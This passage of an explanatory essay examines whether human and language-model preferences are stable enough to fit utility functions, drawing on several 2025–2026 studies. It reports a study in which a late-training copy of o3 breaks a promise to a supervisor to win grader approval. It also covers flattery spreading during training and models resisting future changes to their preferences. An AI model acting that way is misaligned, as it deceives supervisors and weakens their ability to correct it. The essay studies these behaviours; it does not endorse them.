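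The remedy is to add a group who give both sets of ratings before they choose. The choice can't have caused any gap that opens up between their two ratings. If the gap grows by 2 points among people who chose in between and by 1.5 points among those who chose afterwards, the choice can account for only half a point. Later experiments with controls of this kind still found an effect, but a smaller one than the early designs suggested.

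According to Kanwal and Tran, choosing changes preferences mostly when they are already weak or uncertain, and does so partly through learning and inference. This weakens the finding's challenge to fixed values, because someone unsure which record she prefers may reasonably treat her own choice as evidence of her preference. But if she picked almost at random, the choice is poor evidence, and liking the record more because of it looks like a small change in her values. Brain-imaging studies have found that difficult choices can leave lasting changes in how the brain represents an option's value.

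### Preferences made up when someone asks

Some preferences may not exist until a researcher asks about them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when its results were given as survival rates rather than death rates, though the probabilities were identical. Answers also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or name a price. Someone might choose a ticket for a likely small prize over one for an unlikely large prize, yet ask £8 to sell the first and £9 to sell the second. A utility function fitted to her choices would rank the tickets in the opposite order from one fitted to her prices.

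Someone who believes people have hidden stable preferences can treat one of the two answers as a mistake, but needs a reason for choosing which one. In the medical case, the wording may also convey a little new information, since a doctor who mentions survival may seem to be recommending the treatment. New information seems unlikely to explain the reversal between choosing and pricing.

This evidence suggests that people have firm preferences about some things and work out their preferences about others only when asked. Hardly anyone would come to prefer $1,000 to $1,010 because of how the question was worded. But when Ruth was in her thirties, she might have answered a question about her Saturday with "the cello" or "the marsh" depending on how a friend phrased it.

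### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have preferences coherent enough for a utility function to represent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

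They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard tool for noisy choices. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the language model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If parrots have an average utility of 1, mugs have 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the language model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

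Mazeika and colleagues sampled roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes and checked the fitted utilities on pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to coin tosses. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test also had better-fitting utilities, with a correlation of about 0.76. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer with scale. In the largest models, they appeared in fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

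The larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. Simple statistical tools could predict the fitted utilities from the internal activity of large models, but hardly at all from that of a small one.

This is much more informative than the whole-history function. About 1,000 numbers summarise nearly 125,000 comparisons and predict others that were not used in the fit. So the models' answers are not random, and the fit could have failed, as it did for the coin tosses.

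It is less clear whether the fit reveals a model's values. Suppose a model answers every question by guessing which outcome most writers on the internet would call better. Its answers would be transitive and a utility function would fit them well, but they would be predictions about writers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more, and suspect that overlapping training text causes this. They reply that a utility function has more structure than a simple bias and that a model can act on it. To test whether models do so, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Larger models more often picked the option with the highest fitted utility. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, picked it 36.6% of the time.

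The fitted functions also don't predict how a model's values will change. Mazeika and colleagues retrained the same small model to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. One utility function can describe the model before the training and another can describe it afterwards, but no one could work out the second from the first.

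Some of their results suggest instability. Larger models discounted delayed rewards along hyperbolic curves, the pattern found in people. Strotz's result implies that models would sometimes reject their own earlier plans if they chose by those curves at every date. Larger models were also less willing to accept large future reversals of their preferences, as the goal-preservation argument predicts. But both findings come from models' answers about hypothetical futures, and a model can give such answers without acting to protect its preferences.

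### Forced answers and changed wording

The A-or-B format requires a model to name one outcome even if it has no preference, so the finding that models have a preference about nearly everything is partly a product of the format. Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. A model with no preference should answer inconsistently, and GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%. But averaging over the two orders hides one kind of inconsistency. If a model always picks the first option when the outcomes are close, it chooses each outcome ten times out of twenty, and the analysis records indifference. The disagreement between Ruth's avatars about the cello and the wetland suggests a better check. A researcher could slightly improve one outcome and see whether the model now prefers it, as it should if it was really indifferent.

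*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reviews studies in which models' choices varied with the order of the options, how the question was asked, the persona in the instructions and the amount of reasoning. In some of them, stated preferences failed to predict what the model did next. High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that preferences stay stable under such changes or predict behavior, since those pairs came in the same format as the rest.

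Agents that act on somebody else's goal have the same weakness. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents from five model families in simulated online shops where exactly one product was best by the customer's stated criteria. The agents bought that product 78.6% of the time in neutral shops and 17.3% of the time when shops with the same products and facts used common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and hidden fees.

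In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to buy a laptop with light weight and long battery life, without being told which mattered more. It treated whichever preference came first as more important. Among the laptops it had inspected, it bought the one that best met the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one wording, and in 41 of 50 when the order of the preferences was reversed.

When Li and colleagues made the agent pin down the customer's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying, GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the hardest tasks rose from 0% to 80%. More reasoning also helped. The agent's failures therefore look mostly like errors in carrying out a goal, not a change in what it values. An observer who assumed that the agent was maximising something would have mistaken these errors for a preference for sponsored laptops.

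### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels and colleagues built a model to avoid that kind of confusion. Its first part is a utility function of the agent's own money X, its partner's money Y and an environmental outcome E. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

U = θₘ × [(1 − θₐ) × X + θₐ × Y] − θₑ × |X − Y| + θₙ × E.

The number θₐ measures altruism, from 0 (only my money counts) to 1 (only yours does). The other three numbers are the weights on money, equality and the environment.

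In one of their games, each player can keep a token or contribute it. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the player cares only about money. With θₐ = 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 and keeping is worth 0.5, so the player contributes. With θₐ = 0, contributing is worth 0.6 and keeping is worth 1, so the player keeps the token.

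The second part describes how decisions go wrong. An agent may look only one round ahead, discount later rounds, repeat its last move or answer at random. It may also choose imprecisely, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). If contributing is worth 1.0 and keeping 0.8, the agent contributes 88% of the time at β = 10 but only 55% at β = 1, though its preferences are the same.

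Abels and colleagues estimated both parts together for three current open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Each model played 500 versions of three games involving a public good, a shared risk and a shared resource. Each also took 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five that Abels and colleagues designed.

In the tests, all three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. But in the games, their altruism was close to zero, and they put less weight on the environment than in the tests. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves in that round than their test answers predicted.

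Models fitted in one game helped to predict choices in the others, so they had captured something fairly general about how the agents play. One explanation is that the games reveal what the agents really value and the tests are useless. Another is that the word "game" and a list of payoffs may make an agent's own score more prominent. In Dietrich and List's terms, different dimensions would then be salient in tests and games, while the value functions stay the same. Choosing between these explanations would require a rule for salience, which their theory leaves open.

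The models followed instructions about what to value, up to a point. Abels and colleagues wrote personas with 24 different sets of priorities, and the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the setting. But when they told models to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.985 in the shared-risk game and 0.423 in the shared-resource game. A decomposition into money, equality and environment therefore describes behaviour within each setting quite well, but the weights can differ between settings even when the instructions are the same. Each game lasted at most five rounds and started from a fresh conversation, so we can't tell from these estimates whether a model's priorities drift over a long conversation.

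### The same model at two points in its training

Training changes a model far more than any conversation does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run of reinforcement learning without safety training, to find out whether the model had come to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to observe because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves just like one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

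Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
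|---|---|---|
| Early copy breaks its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy breaks its promise | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues prefer to measure such gaps in log-odds, which don't compress differences near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

Of the designs here, this one comes closest to separating a change in values from new information. The early and late copies learned the same things about the grader but responded differently. If the late copy had only absorbed the documents more thoroughly, it should also have become more responsive to the wishes of users and leadership. In a related set of 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues set those parties against each other without involving the grader, and the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

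The late copy might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further modification. Its behaviour would depend on its beliefs about the grader in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish a fundamental preference from a derived one. Højmark and colleagues planted these beliefs through training because they found that models sometimes recognise direct questions about graders as a test and give the answer they expect to score well. The same behaviour could distort surveys that ask models what they prefer.

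The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) found no such effect when it applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after a similar stage of training.

### How a trait can spread without being rewarded

A utility function fitted to each copy of o3 would record that something had changed between them. To explain the change, researchers have borrowed from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of a trait during reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use for traits in a population. In its simplest form,

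change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z),

where z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which a training step multiplies each answer's probability, averaging 1.

Suppose a model gives ten equally likely answers to a question, five correct and five wrong. Three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones flatter the user, so 40% flatter. A training step that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8. The share of flattering answers becomes (3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 44%. If training continues until every answer is correct, it reaches 60%. Flattery spreads without being rewarded because more of the correct answers happened to be flattering. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In language models they trained, estimates from the equation closely tracked the measured changes.

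Unlike a fitted utility function, the equation connects one state of the model to the next. But someone has to specify the trait beforehand, and the covariance can change during training. The starting model also matters, because pure reweighting can't create a trait that no answer has, much as Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), different base models had different tendencies to check their work and backtrack after reinforcement learning.

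Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they have so far mostly made in words. The variety of training may affect these pressures. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominate no matter how rare it is at the start.

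Suppose developers spread 100 training steps evenly over ten environments, and each step multiplies the odds of whatever strategy succeeded by 1.1. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced ten times, which multiplies its odds by about 2.6. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards succeeds in every environment, so it is reinforced 100 times and its odds grow by a factor of nearly 14,000. It could start out a thousand times rarer than the habit and still become more common. If all 100 steps took place in the one environment where the habit works, both would be reinforced equally and the habit would remain more common. Developers could test for this effect by training copies of one model on few and on many environments, then giving each copy Højmark and colleagues' pair of contradictory beliefs.
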